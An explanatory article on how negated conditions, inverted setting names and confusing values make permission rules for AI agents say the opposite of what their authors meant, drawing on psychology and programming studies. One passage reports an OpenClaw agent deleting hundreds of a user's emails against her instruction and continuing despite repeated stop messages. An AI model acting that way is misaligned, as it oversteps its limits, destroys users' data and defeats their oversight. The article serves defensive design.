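# Polarity and negation errors in safety rules for AI agents

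## How a safety rule can say the opposite of what its author meant

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a request, such as a shell command to run or a message to send, and the software carries it out and returns the result. Many requests are calls to tools, which are operations that email services, banks, file stores and other programs offer to agents. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for these calls, in which the agent's software requests a list of a service's tools and then calls them by name. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a checking program between the agent and the service can stop a call before it arrives.

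People who run AI agents write rules to allow some actions, require a person's approval for others and block the rest. Each rule has a condition, which determines the actions it matches, and an effect, which is allow, ask or deny. Conditions, effects and the names and values of settings all have a polarity, meaning that they point towards permitting or refusing. A polarity error reverses the intended outcome for some actions, even though the rule's author had the right actions in mind. For example, an author who wants to stop an agent from emailing outsiders may write a rule that blocks emails to colleagues and allows emails to outsiders.

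### Where authors write rules, and what enforces them

The simplest place for a rule is a setting, a named option with a value. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, describes two such settings. `sandbox_mode` controls how much of the machine the agent can touch without approval, and `approval_policy` controls when it stops to ask a person.

Lists give finer control. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has allow, ask and deny lists. Each entry names a tool and usually a pattern. For example, `Bash(git push *)` in the deny list blocks shell commands that begin with `git push`. If a list isn't precise enough, an author can write policy code, a program that receives the proposed action and returns a decision. Claude Code calls these programs hooks and runs them just before it would ask a person for permission. A hook can refuse the action, require the permission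 request or skip it.

Authors also write rules as ordinary prose in text files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the model reads when it starts work on a project. A rule typed into the chat applies to one conversation.

Rules written in prose differ from the other kinds because the model itself applies them. Anthropic writes that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model tries to do but doesn't change what Claude Code allows. If the model decides to push code to a shared server, for example, it writes the command and Claude Code checks it against the lists. The command then runs, waits for a person or fails, regardless of how the model understands the rule. A rule that software outside the model applies is an enforced rule. A rule written as text for the model to read is an instruction, and it blocks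 nothing by itself. OpenAI makes the same distinction for Codex, whose users rely on enforced limits as well as the agent's intentions.

When Claude Code's permission lists conflict, it applies them in a fixed order, so an author can work out the result beforehand. But Anthropic warns that if two instructions in CLAUDE.md files contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

Enforcing a rule in code does not fix a mistake in it, though. If an author writes a condition backwards in policy code, the software applies it backwards every time. A model may infer what the author meant from a garbled sentence, but a pattern matcher only applies the condition as written.

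### The mismatch as a set of actions

The gap between intended and enforced policy is much older than AI agents. Bishop and Peisert, in *Your Security Policy is What??*, describe institutions that ban unencrypted connections while their own servers accept them. They also show why watching a system's behaviour can miss the gap. An auditor wants to confirm that no machine accepts telnet, an old and unencrypted way of logging in remotely. The auditor tries the machines, finds that none answers, and passes the site, but many of them have a line in a configuration file that will start telnet at the next reboot. What a site enforces depends on its whole configuration, and a few trials test only part of it.

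Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, provide a way to state exactly how a rule differs from what its author meant. They worked with policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules. An XACML policy takes a request and returns permit, deny or, if no rule covers the request, not-applicable. Their program, Margrave, compares two versions of a policy and lists the requests on which the decisions differ. In one demonstration, they carelessly added teaching assistants to a university's grading policy, with the same rights as professors. Margrave found eight changes that granted new access, four of which concerned the external grades that only professors should assign. Someone who expected no change to external grades would see immediately that the new policy was wrong.

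Put the author's intention in the place of one of the two versions, and the same comparison defines the mismatch. Let A be the set of actions an agent could take. Write I(a) for the effect the author intends for action a, and W(a) for its effective permission, which is what actually happens to it once the software has combined all the rules and defaults. Both take the values allow, ask or deny. The mismatch is then

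M = {a ∈ A : I(a) ≠ W(a)}.

From strictest to most lenient, the effects are deny, ask, and allow. If the written effect W(a) is more lenient than the intended effect I(a), the rule lets through what the author meant to stop, which is called over-permission. If W(a) is stricter than I(a), the result is over-refusal.

A program can compute W for every action, including those the author wrote nothing about. The intended function, I, exists in the author's mind, and the author may have no view on many actions until the agent takes them. Margrave can compare two written policies, but it cannot compare a written policy with what its author intended.

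This example shows how a polarity error puts members in the set M. A company's agent handles email. The policy's author wants it to search, draft and write to colleagues freely, to ask before deleting anything, and never to write to outsiders. The policy code requires the agent to ask before deleting and allows any action no rule covers. For sending, the author should have written "if the recipient is external, deny" but wrote "if the recipient is not external, deny".

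| Action | Intended | Written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | allow | allow | match |
| Draft a reply | allow | allow | match |
| Send to a colleague | allow | deny | over-refusal |
| Send to an outsider | deny | allow | over-permission |
| Delete a message | ask | ask | match |

M contains two of the five actions, both because of one extra word. The author was right to distinguish colleagues from outsiders, and the code separates them correctly but treats each group as the other. Inverted conditions like this one tend to produce over-refusal and over-permission together, because the rule blocks what it should allow for one group and allows what it should block for the other.

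Policy experts make this mistake too. To show how a general policy might turn into settings, Bishop and Peisert start from the rule that only people with a login may use a system. From it they derive a switch for anonymous file transfer, which should be off, and a switch for passwords on the web server, which should be on. Their example sets both switches by the same test (whether the user's login permission equals NO), so they always match and one of them must be wrong. The configuration printed underneath has the intended values, which suggests that they knew what they meant and that only the condition is wrong.

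### Where the direction can flip

Polarity can reverse in a setting's value, in the default, in precedence or in a condition.

A setting's value can mean the opposite of what the rule's author expects. In the interface that Yan built for people without a software background, "never" means the agent is forbidden to take an action, but in Codex, `approval_policy = "never"` means the agent does not stop for approval.

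A rule's author may assume that the software blocks any action no rule matches, when its default is to allow it. For example, OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page as of May 2026, commands on the host machine run without a prompt unless the owner tightens the settings.

Precedence determines the outcome when matching rules disagree. An author might deny `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, and allow the harmless `aws s3 ls`, expecting the narrower rule to take precedence. But Claude Code checks deny rules first, so it refuses `aws s3 ls` too.

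An extra or missing "not" in a condition swaps the actions that match it with the actions that don't, as in the email example.

Two of these mistakes can cancel each other out. If an author inverts a condition and also picks the wrong effect, the rule may still work until someone corrects only one of the mistakes.

### Mismatches with other causes

The set M records which actions go wrong and leaves open why. Several other mistakes fill it too, and they need different repairs.

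A pattern can match too much or too little. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` covers the file-listing command `ls` with any arguments, but `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers `lsof`, a different program. Anthropic also gives an example of a pattern that is too narrow, `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which is meant to restrict the download program curl to GitHub but doesn't match GitHub's https address. What a rule covers also depends on which settings file it is in. A deny rule for `/secrets/**` in a user's personal settings protects a folder called secrets inside Claude Code's own settings directory, but not the project's secrets folder.

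In each of these cases, the author chose the right effect but made the condition too broad or too narrow, so the fix is to adjust the condition. That would not have fixed the email rule, because its condition already covered the right cases.

An author can also forget a rule because a situation doesn't come to mind. Later in their grading example, Fisler and colleagues let relatives of professors enrol in classes and receive grades. Margrave found that a professor married to another professor could then both assign and receive grades, although no rule had been reversed.

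A forgotten rule and a misjudged default can look identical in the file, since both leave out a rule that should be there. If the author never considered deletion, the rule was forgotten. An author who considered deletion but left it out, believing that the software refuses whatever the list does not mention, had the right action in mind but got its direction wrong, which is a polarity error. Someone else reading the file usually cannot tell which happened without asking.

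Finally, an agent can disregard an instruction that has nothing wrong with it. In the best-known case, from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts. She had told the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows that she asked what was going on at 6:00 pm and told the agent to stop three times by 6:03, while it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's later estimate that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

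Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out the instruction.

That explains why the deletions began, but it does less to explain why they continued, since her messages telling the agent to stop were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of her three messages was just that word. If the readers were right, OpenClaw had an enforced stop rule, but its pattern was too narrow to match what a frightened person types.

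When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence about what was in the model's context during the deletions, because her question had just restated the rule.

This was not a polarity error, because her wording asked for restraint and there is no sign that the agent ever took it for permission. Yan cites the incident to show that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. As a remedy, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware points out that this file survives compaction, which makes the rule less likely to be forgotten, but the rule is still text for a model to read and has the same limitation.

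OpenClaw offers an enforced version of "confirm before acting". According to the May 2026 page, setting `ask` to `always` makes every command on the host wait for a person's approval, and running commands is how the agent in Yue's screenshot was deleting mail. Compaction cannot erase this setting, but the author still has to choose the right value. If `ask` is `off`, OpenClaw stops requesting approval, and if `security` is also set to `full`, it runs every command.

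## Why people misread negated sentences and conditions

In the email rule above, one extra "not" swapped colleagues with outsiders. An author might catch such a mistake on rereading, but decades of experiments have found that people read negated statements more slowly than positive ones and misunderstand them more often. Sentences with several negations are even harder, and almost half of the professional programmers tested get some combinations of "not" and "or" wrong.

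### A single negation

Psychologists have timed people's responses to negative statements since Peter Wason's experiments in the late 1950s. The best-known task comes from Clark and Chase (1972), who ran four experiments in which people judged whether a sentence correctly described a picture. In a version described by Psychology Software Tools, a star and a plus sign appear on a screen, one above the other, followed by a sentence about their positions, such as "star isn't above plus". The person presses one key for true and another for false.

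Clark and Chase proposed that people turn both the picture and the sentence into short statements and compare them part by part. They start with the answer "true" and reverse it each time two parts don't match. Suppose the star is above the plus:

| Sentence | Mismatches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | none | true |
| The plus is above the star | order | false |
| The star is not above the plus | negation | false |
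| The plus is not above the star | order, negation | true |

Each reversal takes time, so the model predicts a response time of

T = t₀ + c·x + d·y,

where t₀ is the time for the simplest sentence, c is the cost of a mismatch in order and d is the cost of a negation. x is 1 if the order differs and 0 if it doesn't, and y does the same for the negation. The last sentence should take longest, even though it is true, because the reader reverses the answer twice. The model also shows how a careful reader could arrive at exactly the wrong answer. Anyone who loses track of one reversal ends up with the opposite of the truth.

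Cheng and Huang (1980), in *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures*, found that when a picture came after a sentence, people took in the picture faster if it matched the sentence.

People don't always follow the steps in Clark and Chase's model. *Verifying negative sentences* (Wang, Sun and Breheny, 2021) describes two strategies, and studies have found people using both. In the two-step strategy, a person checks the sentence without its "not" and then reverses the answer. In the one-step strategy, the person works out which situations would make the whole sentence true and looks for one of them. *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison* (Tversky, 1975) found that how people store the sentence depends on when they see the picture. They store it in words when the picture is in front of them, but turn it into a mental image when the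 picture comes later.

If a star and a plus can be arranged in only two ways, a person can picture "star isn't above plus" as a plus above a star and no longer has to remember the "not". Most safety rules can't be pictured this way. "Do not delete the backups", for example, leaves thousands of permitted actions, and no single picture covers them all.

### Context makes a negation easier

The sentences in these experiments are also odd. People usually deny something because somebody might have believed it, but nobody had suggested that the star was above the plus. Wang and colleagues report that context influences which strategy people use, so the word "not" does not always lead to the two-step procedure and its delay.

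Prohibitions in safety rules usually have the context that the star-and-plus sentences lack. An author writes "never email customers" because the agent has an email tool and might well use it to contact them. This wording identifies the danger directly, whereas a positive version would have to list everyone the agent may email. The delays measured with stars and pluses therefore probably overstate the difficulty that a plain "never" causes. They are more relevant to a rule whose reader doesn't know why anyone would want to do the forbidden thing.

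### Several negations in one sentence

Wason and Reich (1979), in *A verbal illusion*, studied the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean that every head injury deserves attention, however trivial. It literally means that every head injury should be ignored, however trivial, just as "No error is too small to be reported" means that every error should be reported, however small.

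"No error is too small to be reported" means that no error is so small that nobody needs to report it, so people should report every error. "No injury is too trivial to be ignored" has the same structure, but it literally means that people may ignore every injury. An injury "too trivial to be ignored" would have to be so trivial that nobody should ignore it, which makes no sense because triviality is a reason to ignore things.

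To read the sentence correctly, a reader has to combine "no", the hidden negative in "too trivial to" and the negative meaning of "ignore". But what the reader knows about head injuries suggests a sensible piece of medical advice that uses the same words. Once the reader has found that message, they have no reason to check the grammar. Later experiments replicated the effect and tried warning people that something was wrong with the sentence. The warning helped somewhat, but the misreading remained robust.

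A safety rule can literally mean the opposite of what its author intended. "No payment is too small to skip approval" sounds strict, but it literally lets every payment skip approval. Reviewers will probably understand what the author meant, so they won't correct it. The mistake may go unnoticed until someone translates the sentence into code word for word.

Two negations always cancel exactly in policy code, but they don't always cancel in ordinary language. Someone who calls a plan "not impossible" usually means something weaker than "possible". Sherman (1976) distinguished logical negation from negation in language, which doesn't necessarily follow the rules of logic.

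### Negation in code

Programmers work with formal logic every day, but *Clean Code*, a well-known programming handbook, still tells them to avoid negative conditions. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* (Baron, Granot and colleagues, 2024) points out that no systematic experiments had backed this advice. In its experiment, 205 professional developers read short programs with three true-or-false variables and a condition that joined all three with "and" or with "or". They had to say whether each program would print A or B.

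Adding one negation to a condition made it slower to read, and adding a second made it slower still. A third made no significant difference. Baron and colleagues suspect that this is because a condition with three negations is regular, with a "not" in front of every variable, so the reader doesn't have to keep track of which ones are negated.

The developers rarely made mistakes, except on conditions with double negations. One such condition, "not (not p and not q)", means "p or q" and has three negations. The developers took longer on it than on the equivalent "not not p or not not q", which has four, perhaps because two adjacent negations are easy to cancel. The number of negations in a rule is therefore only a rough guide to how hard the rule is to read.

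Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson (2019), in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, had already found that some negations do far more damage than others. They asked 220 programmers to work out what short programs print. Several of the programs tested whether a number was between 0 and 10, between 20 and 30, or between 40 and 50, but they expressed the test in different ways:

| How the condition expressed the test | Wrong answers |
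|---|---|
| The number is in one of the three ranges | 8% |
| It is between 0 and 50, and not in either gap | 16% |
| It is not below 0, not in either gap and not above 50 | 18% |
| It is not (below 0, in either gap or above 50) | 36% |

The second version did not differ reliably from the first in errors, and people read it slightly faster on average. A person might also naturally describe the ranges this way, as one span with two gaps. The last version puts a single "not" before a long list joined by "or", and people made more than four times as many errors with it as with the positive version.

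Names in code can also contain negation. In an experiment from his doctoral thesis, *Not Easy To Understand*, Baron (2025) showed 268 developers short programs about a list of fruit. Each program used a variable named `hasFruit`, `hasNoFruit` or `isEmpty` to store whether the list had anything in it. The developers read `hasNoFruit` more slowly than either of the others. `isEmpty` has the same meaning as `hasNoFruit`, but its reading time did not differ significantly from that of `hasFruit`, so the explicit "no" seems to slow readers more than the negative meaning does.

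The worst results came from putting the programming symbol for "not" in front of a name that already contained "no". In `!hasNoFruit`, a person has to process two negations, although the computer processes only the `!`. The expression means the same as `hasFruit`, but it took much longer to read and led to more errors.

One exception in the same experiment fits the evidence on context. In a loop that repeats until its work is finished, developers had no more trouble with `while (notDone)` than with the positive `while (hasMoreWork)`. Baron suggests that "while not done" naturally describes what a loop does. In a loop that filled a list up to a limit, however, developers read `notFull` more slowly than `hasSpace`.

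### Checking one case and knowing them all

In all these programming experiments, people worked out what a condition does with one given input, but someone writing a safety rule needs to know what the rule does with every action.

In *Tracing vs. comprehension*, Baron and Feitelson (2026) tested both abilities on 362 developers, more than half of whom had over six years of experience. They used all 16 conditions that join two variables with "and" or "or", with or without a "not" in front of each variable and the whole expression. The variables described shapes, such as whether a shape was square or green. In the first part, the developers saw one shape and said what a program using the condition would print. In the second, they saw a diagram of two overlapping circles with four areas (square only, green only, both, neither) and marked every area where the condition was true.

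For a single shape, the median time for a correct answer rose roughly linearly with the number of negations, n. It was about 4.4 + 2.5n seconds if the negations applied only to the variables, and about 6.3 + 2.7n seconds if there was also a "not" in front of the whole expression. Each negation added about 2.6 seconds, and negating the whole expression added about 2 more. Clark and Chase proposed the same kind of additive model for stars and pluses, though the delays here are much longer than in a task with one short sentence.

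The second part did not follow any such formula, and the developers made far more mistakes. Overall, 90% of answers about single shapes were correct, compared with 70% of answers about all four areas. These are some of the results:

| Condition | Correct for one case | Correct for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 97% | 95% |
| p or q | 98% | 81% |
| p and not q | 96% | 92% |
| p or not q | 98% | 56% |
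| not p and not q | 96% | 95% |
| not p or not q | 91% | 55% |
| not (p and q) | 88% | 68% |
| not (not p or not q) | 79% | 52% |

The first and last conditions mean the same thing. Some of the gap between the columns may come from the test, since the diagrams were unfamiliar, needed more clicks and always came second. But these factors cannot explain the differences within the right-hand column. Adding "not" to "and" lowered accuracy only a little, and "or" was fairly easy by itself, but combining "not" with "or" brought accuracy down to about 55%.

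"P or not q" is the most worrying line in the table for anyone who checks rules by trying an example, because nearly everyone could work out what it does in a given case, but almost half could not say which cases it covers.

For "square or not green", people tended to mistakenly leave out green squares. A green square satisfies the condition because it is square, but Baron and Feitelson think people are reluctant to include it because it contradicts the words "not green". A rule for an email agent could have the same form, such as "allow if the recipient is a colleague or the message is not confidential". This rule allows confidential messages to colleagues. A reviewer who makes the same mistake will overlook that case and believe the rule is stricter than it is. If the rule said "deny" instead of "allow", the reviewer would underestimate how much it blocks.

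Another common mistake was to move a "not" inside the brackets without changing "and" to "or". "Not (external and confidential)" is true of every message except a confidential one to an outsider. People who make this mistake read it as "not external and not confidential", which is true only of non-confidential messages between colleagues.

Some answers were complete reversals. For "not (not p and not q)", the correct areas are p only, q only and both. A common wrong answer was the one remaining area, neither p nor q, which results from working out the brackets and then forgetting the "not" in front. Someone who misread an allow rule this way would think everything it permits is refused, and vice versa.

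### Writing a negation

Nearly all of this evidence is about reading. It is relevant to rule writers because they reread their own rules and other people review them. Baron notes that developers increasingly have to check code written by AI tools, and that trying a couple of inputs isn't enough. But the error rates don't measure how often someone with a clear intention writes the opposite of what they mean. Someone who knows what a rule is for might make fewer mistakes than a study participant reading about squares, or might be worse at spotting them because the intended meaning comes to mind easily.

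The evidence on writing is thinner. In *Tabular and Textual Methods for Selecting Objects from a Group*, Pane and Myers studied how people without programming experience express and interpret queries with "and", "or" and "not". They found that people use "and" to mean two things, depending on context. "Delete drafts and spam" means anything that is a draft or spam, while "delete messages that are old and unread" means only messages that are both. How much of the query a "not" applied to also depended on whether the next connecting word was "and" or "or".

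That second finding can produce a serious polarity error. Suppose an author writes "allow messages that are not confidential or external", meaning that a message must be neither. Most programming languages apply "not" only to the term right after it, so a literal translation, `not confidential or external`, allows every external message, including confidential ones. The author wanted to refuse all of these. The code handles only messages to colleagues as intended.

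A programmer would fix this by adding brackets and writing `not (confidential or external)`. But Pane and Myers found that people without training often ignore brackets, so the corrected rule might look the same as the broken one to the person who wrote it. They proposed a table for entering queries instead, so that people don't have to use the words "and", "or" and "not".

"Unless" is also a negation, because it means "if not". "Ask before sending unless the recipient is a colleague" tells the agent to ask if the recipient is not a colleague, but leaves unclear what it should do if the recipient is one. The author may mean that the agent can always write to colleagues without asking, or only that this rule doesn't apply to them and others might.

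People sometimes leave the negation out. Baron describes a study by Herman and colleagues in which students translated English into logical expressions. When a recipe said to use cinnamon by itself, students tended to include the cinnamon but forget to exclude the other ingredients. Someone turning "the agent may use only the calendar" into a rule could likewise allow the calendar but forget to block the other tools. That rule would limit the agent to the calendar only if the software refuses whatever the rules don't mention.

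Even people who warn about negation make mistakes with it. Baron found an online guide that tells programmers negations easily confuse people and advises avoiding them. Its example is a condition that is true when something is not a car, or not electric, or not fast, or not awesome. The guide translates this into English as a car that isn't electric "and it's not fast and it's not awesome", mistakenly replacing "or" with "and".

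## Settings whose name and value point in opposite directions

A setting is often the shortest rule an author writes. The product's developers choose the name and the author adds only a value, such as `true`, so the meaning depends on both. If the name contains a negation, the author has the same difficulty that Baron's developers had with `!hasNoFruit`.

A true/false setting gives the agent more freedom if its name describes a permission and its value is true, or if its name describes a restriction and its value is false. The other two combinations give the agent less freedom. For example, `allowUploads = false` prevents the agent from uploading, while `disableUploads = false` lets it upload. Someone who overlooks one negative, whether in the name or the value, gets the opposite of what they wanted.

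The rule relies on the value being either `true` or `false`, and on `false` being the exact opposite of `true`. Each of these assumptions is wrong for some settings that agents use.

### Negative names

Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists the settings that control it. These are five of them:

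| Setting | What `true` does | Stricter value | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `enabled` | turns the sandbox on | true | off |
| `failIfUnavailable` | makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start | true | false |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | lets the agent retry a blocked command outside the sandbox | false | true |
| `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` | runs sandboxed commands without a permission prompt | false | false |
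| `filesystem.disabled` | removes the sandbox's limits on files | false | false |

Someone who wants every protection might set all five to `true`. That turns the sandbox on but removes much of its protection. Sandboxed commands can read and write anywhere on the machine and mostly run without a prompt, and the agent can retry failed commands outside the sandbox. Setting all five to `false` leaves no sandbox. The strictest combination is two `true` and three `false`, and a user can only find it by reading each name separately.

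`allowUnsandboxedCommands = false` is probably the hardest to read, because it denies permission to bypass a restriction, the sandbox. Claude Code's menus label the same state "Strict sandbox mode", which is immediately clear.

Another setting has the same negation in its name and its value. Claude Code has a mode called `bypassPermissions`, which runs everything without asking unless a rule requires otherwise. To stop people from using this mode, an author sets `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"`. Someone who reads this as a double negative would wrongly conclude that it permits the mode. Anthropic documents no other value, and the mode stays available if the setting is left out.

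Because the name starts with "disable", many people would guess that the value should be `true`. Claude CLI Mastery's *Permission Deep Dive*, a third-party guide, uses `true` in its example for company administrators and says that Claude Code will then reject bypass mode at startup. The example also puts the setting at the top level of the file, although Anthropic places it inside the `permissions` group. Anthropic does not document what `true` does. If Claude Code ignores that value, an administrator who copied the example will believe bypass mode is blocked when it is still available.

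A text editor might catch the mistake by checking the file against Anthropic's published schema, a machine-readable description of the valid settings. But the schema sometimes lags behind new releases, so Anthropic tells users that a warning about a recently documented setting doesn't necessarily mean the file is wrong. A more reliable check is to start Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which Claude Code rejects if the block is working.

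### When false does not mean the opposite of true

Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` makes the agent's file tools refuse to read anything outside the folders it is working in. Setting it to `false` has the same effect as leaving it out, so the block still applies if any other settings file contains `true`. To permit those reads, an author has to remove the setting from every file that turns it on. An author who expects `false` to permit them will probably end up with an agent that refuses reads it should allow.

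A more serious case comes from Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Its setting `chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove` lists shell commands and gives each one `true` or `false`. The entry `"mkdir": true` lets the agent create folders without asking. The entry `"rm": false`, for the command that deletes files, is ambiguous. The `false` could negate "auto", so that a person decides whether the command runs, or "approve", so that the software refuses it automatically.

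Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that a `false` rule requires approval for a command but does not block it. The *Enterprise VSCode Copilot Chat Settings Guide*, a web page labelled "Generated by AI", wrongly tells companies that `false` blocks a command, and its sample file lists `rm`, `curl` and several others under the comment "BLOCK destructive commands". Microsoft's wording makes this mistake easier, because its page calls the editor's built-in protective rules "deny rules" even though they only require approval.

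Someone who copies the sample file wants to deny a command but gets a confirmation prompt instead. A person can still refuse at the prompt, but it doesn't always appear. At the permission level "Allow all", VS Code runs every tool call without confirmation, and a company that thinks it has blocked `rm` may see little danger in letting its staff choose that level. In sessions where Microsoft's Copilot software runs the agent, that software can also approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks these rules.

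The name of VS Code's `blockDetectedFileWrites` setting also overstates its effect. By default, the setting requires approval when VS Code detects that a command would write files outside the project. "Block" therefore means ask here, whereas it means refuse in Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. VS Code has a clearer name for a similar control, `eligibleForAutoApproval`. Setting a tool to `false` there also means that a person must approve it, which fits the name because a tool that isn't eligible for automatic approval can still be approved manually.

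Another setting, `ignoreDefaultAutoApproveRules`, sounds cautious. An author might turn it on so that VS Code stops approving commands they haven't considered. It does remove the built-in approvals, but it also removes the built-in rules that require approval for risky commands such as `rm`. To let the agent compile a project, for example, an author might write `"/build/": true`, which approves any command containing "build". That rule also matches `rm -r build`, which deletes the build folder. Normally the built-in `false` for `rm` outranks the author's `true` and VS Code asks for approval, but with this setting on, the deletion runs without a prompt.

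### "Never" and "don't ask"

The meaning of "never" depends on what it applies to. Setting `approval_policy` to "never" in OpenAI's Codex means that the agent never asks for approval. In Yan's interface, participants could choose "never" for categories such as "delete something", which meant that the agent should never take that action. Someone used to an interface like Yan's could choose "never" in Codex to prevent deletions, and would instead lose the chance to stop one.

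In Codex, whether "never" allows or blocks an action also depends on `sandbox_mode`. With `danger-full-access`, "never" lets the agent run commands with no sandbox limits and no prompt. With `workspace-write`, the agent can edit files in its project folder but can't request more access. Removing the prompt therefore changes "ask" to "allow" for actions the sandbox permits and to "deny" for all others, unless a separate rule allows them.

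Claude Code has the same ambiguity within one product. When it asks for permission to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule. Its `dontAsk` permission mode, however, refuses nearly every call that would otherwise cause a prompt.

| Wording | Where it appears | What happens instead of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| `never` | Codex's approval policy | the action runs if the sandbox permits it |
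| never | Yan's study interface | the software refuses the action |
| Yes, and don't ask again | Claude Code's permission prompt | matching commands run |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code's permission mode | the software refuses the action |

Users who have clicked "don't ask again" for months could reasonably expect `dontAsk` to let the agent work without interruptions. Instead, the agent will refuse actions they meant to allow, and they will notice quickly because it can't do its job. Expecting Codex's `never` to work like `dontAsk` is more dangerous, because the agent will be allowed to do more than the user intended and will appear to work well.

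The button is clearer than the mode because it starts with "Yes". "Don't ask" specifies only whether the software will ask a person, not what it will do without an answer. The name of Claude Code's `denyInsteadOfPrompting` specifies both. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which Wu and colleagues asked 203 people in the US to imagine a personal AI assistant in 2049 and decide which data it could share with which apps. The choices were "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" and "No, never share". These also separate the decision about sharing from the decision about future questions, and "never" is followed by the verb it applies to.

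### A number that looked like true or false

One of the best-documented misread settings is older than AI agents. It belongs to libcurl, the software library behind the data transfer tool curl. When a program connects securely to a server, the server presents a certificate. The program should check that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the name in the certificate matches the server it wanted to reach. Without the second check, a server with a valid certificate for another website could pose as a bank.

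In libcurl, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controls the check on the signature and takes true or false. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls the check on the name, and in 2012 it took a number:

| Value | Check on the name |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | the certificate must contain a name, but it needn't match |
| 2 (the default) | the name must match the server |

Programmers saw two settings with similar names and set both to `TRUE`. The programming language PHP converts `TRUE` to 1, so when they tried to turn the name check on, they replaced its safe default with a value that let mismatched names through.

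*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) describes this mistake in payment code that Amazon and PayPal gave to online shops. An earlier version of one PayPal library set both options to `FALSE`, which turned off all the checks. In April 2012 PayPal released a version that set both to `TRUE`, which turned on the signature check but still let mismatched names through.

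A function in another PayPal library took a value called `trustAllConnection`, negated it and passed the result to both settings. A programmer who didn't want to trust every connection would pass `false`, which the function turned into `TRUE`. This became 1, so the name didn't have to match. Passing `true` produced 0, which turned the check off entirely. The code handled the double negative correctly, but no input turned on full name checking.

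Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". The programmers mistook a scale from 0 to 2 for a switch. "Verify host" and `TRUE` are both positive, and the programmers were right to expect that together they meant more checking, so this isn't a pure case of inverted polarity. The outcome was still reversed for servers that had a properly signed certificate with the wrong name, because the program connected to them when it should have refused.

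Stenberg (2012), curl's lead developer, replied to *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* on the project's mailing list, under the same title. He complained that the researchers had written a document instead of sending a bug report or a patch. The next day, in *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012), he added that the interface had worked this way for over ten years without an objection. He pointed out that libcurl has no true-or-false options, only numbers. He also noted that the paper's examples all came from PHP, whose own interface to libcurl could perhaps reject a true-or-false value for this setting, and he wanted to avoid changes that would break existing programs.

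His point about PHP is reasonable, since that is where `TRUE` silently became 1. The ten years without objections are weaker evidence. A program with this mistake still connects to the right servers, so the programmer has no reason to object.

Stenberg changed the setting anyway. If a program tried to set the value to 1, version 7.28.1, released on 20 November 2012, returned an error and kept the previous value, normally the default of 2. That protected programs with the old mistake as soon as they used the new library, even if they ignored the error. According to curl's manual, 1 and 2 have had the same effect since version 7.66.0, so `TRUE` now does what the programmers expected. Stenberg dates that change to 2019.

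Looking back on the dispute in *disabling cert checks* (2025), he called the old meaning of 1 "a silly mode to offer", but still denied that the interface was to blame for programs that skip certificate checks. He had searched GitHub and found about 140,000 repositories that appeared to set `VERIFYPEER` to `FALSE`, and another 153,000 matches that set it to 0. Some may have had good reasons, but he judged many to be sloppy.

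These figures show that many programmers turn the check off, and a better name or type wouldn't stop someone who wants it off. But the programmers at Amazon and PayPal who wrote `TRUE` wanted the check on. The interface caused their mistake, and changing the interface fixed it.

### Return codes with two conventions

Policy code also reports its decision as a value, and the software that receives the value has to interpret it in the same way. Programmers commonly use two conventions that disagree about what a number means:

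| Value | Did the step work? | Is the answer yes? |
|---|---|---|
| negative | no, an error occurred | yes |
| 0 | yes | no |
| positive | yes | yes |

The last column looks strange because code that needs a yes-or-no value often treats any number except 0 as yes, including negative numbers.

GnuTLS, another library for secure connections, mixed the two conventions in its certificate check. As Zeek's *Dissecting the GnuTLS Bug* (2014) explains, the function should have returned 0 for a bad certificate and a non-zero value for a good one. But if it failed to extract part of the certificate, such as the signature, it returned a negative error code instead of 0. Because that code was not 0, the calling code treated the certificate as valid.

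Hoger (2014), in *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls*, credits Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos of Red Hat with discovering the vulnerability. Mavrogiannopoulos (2014) fixed it in *corrected return codes*, which added 14 lines and removed 8 so that errors during the check led to a result of 0.

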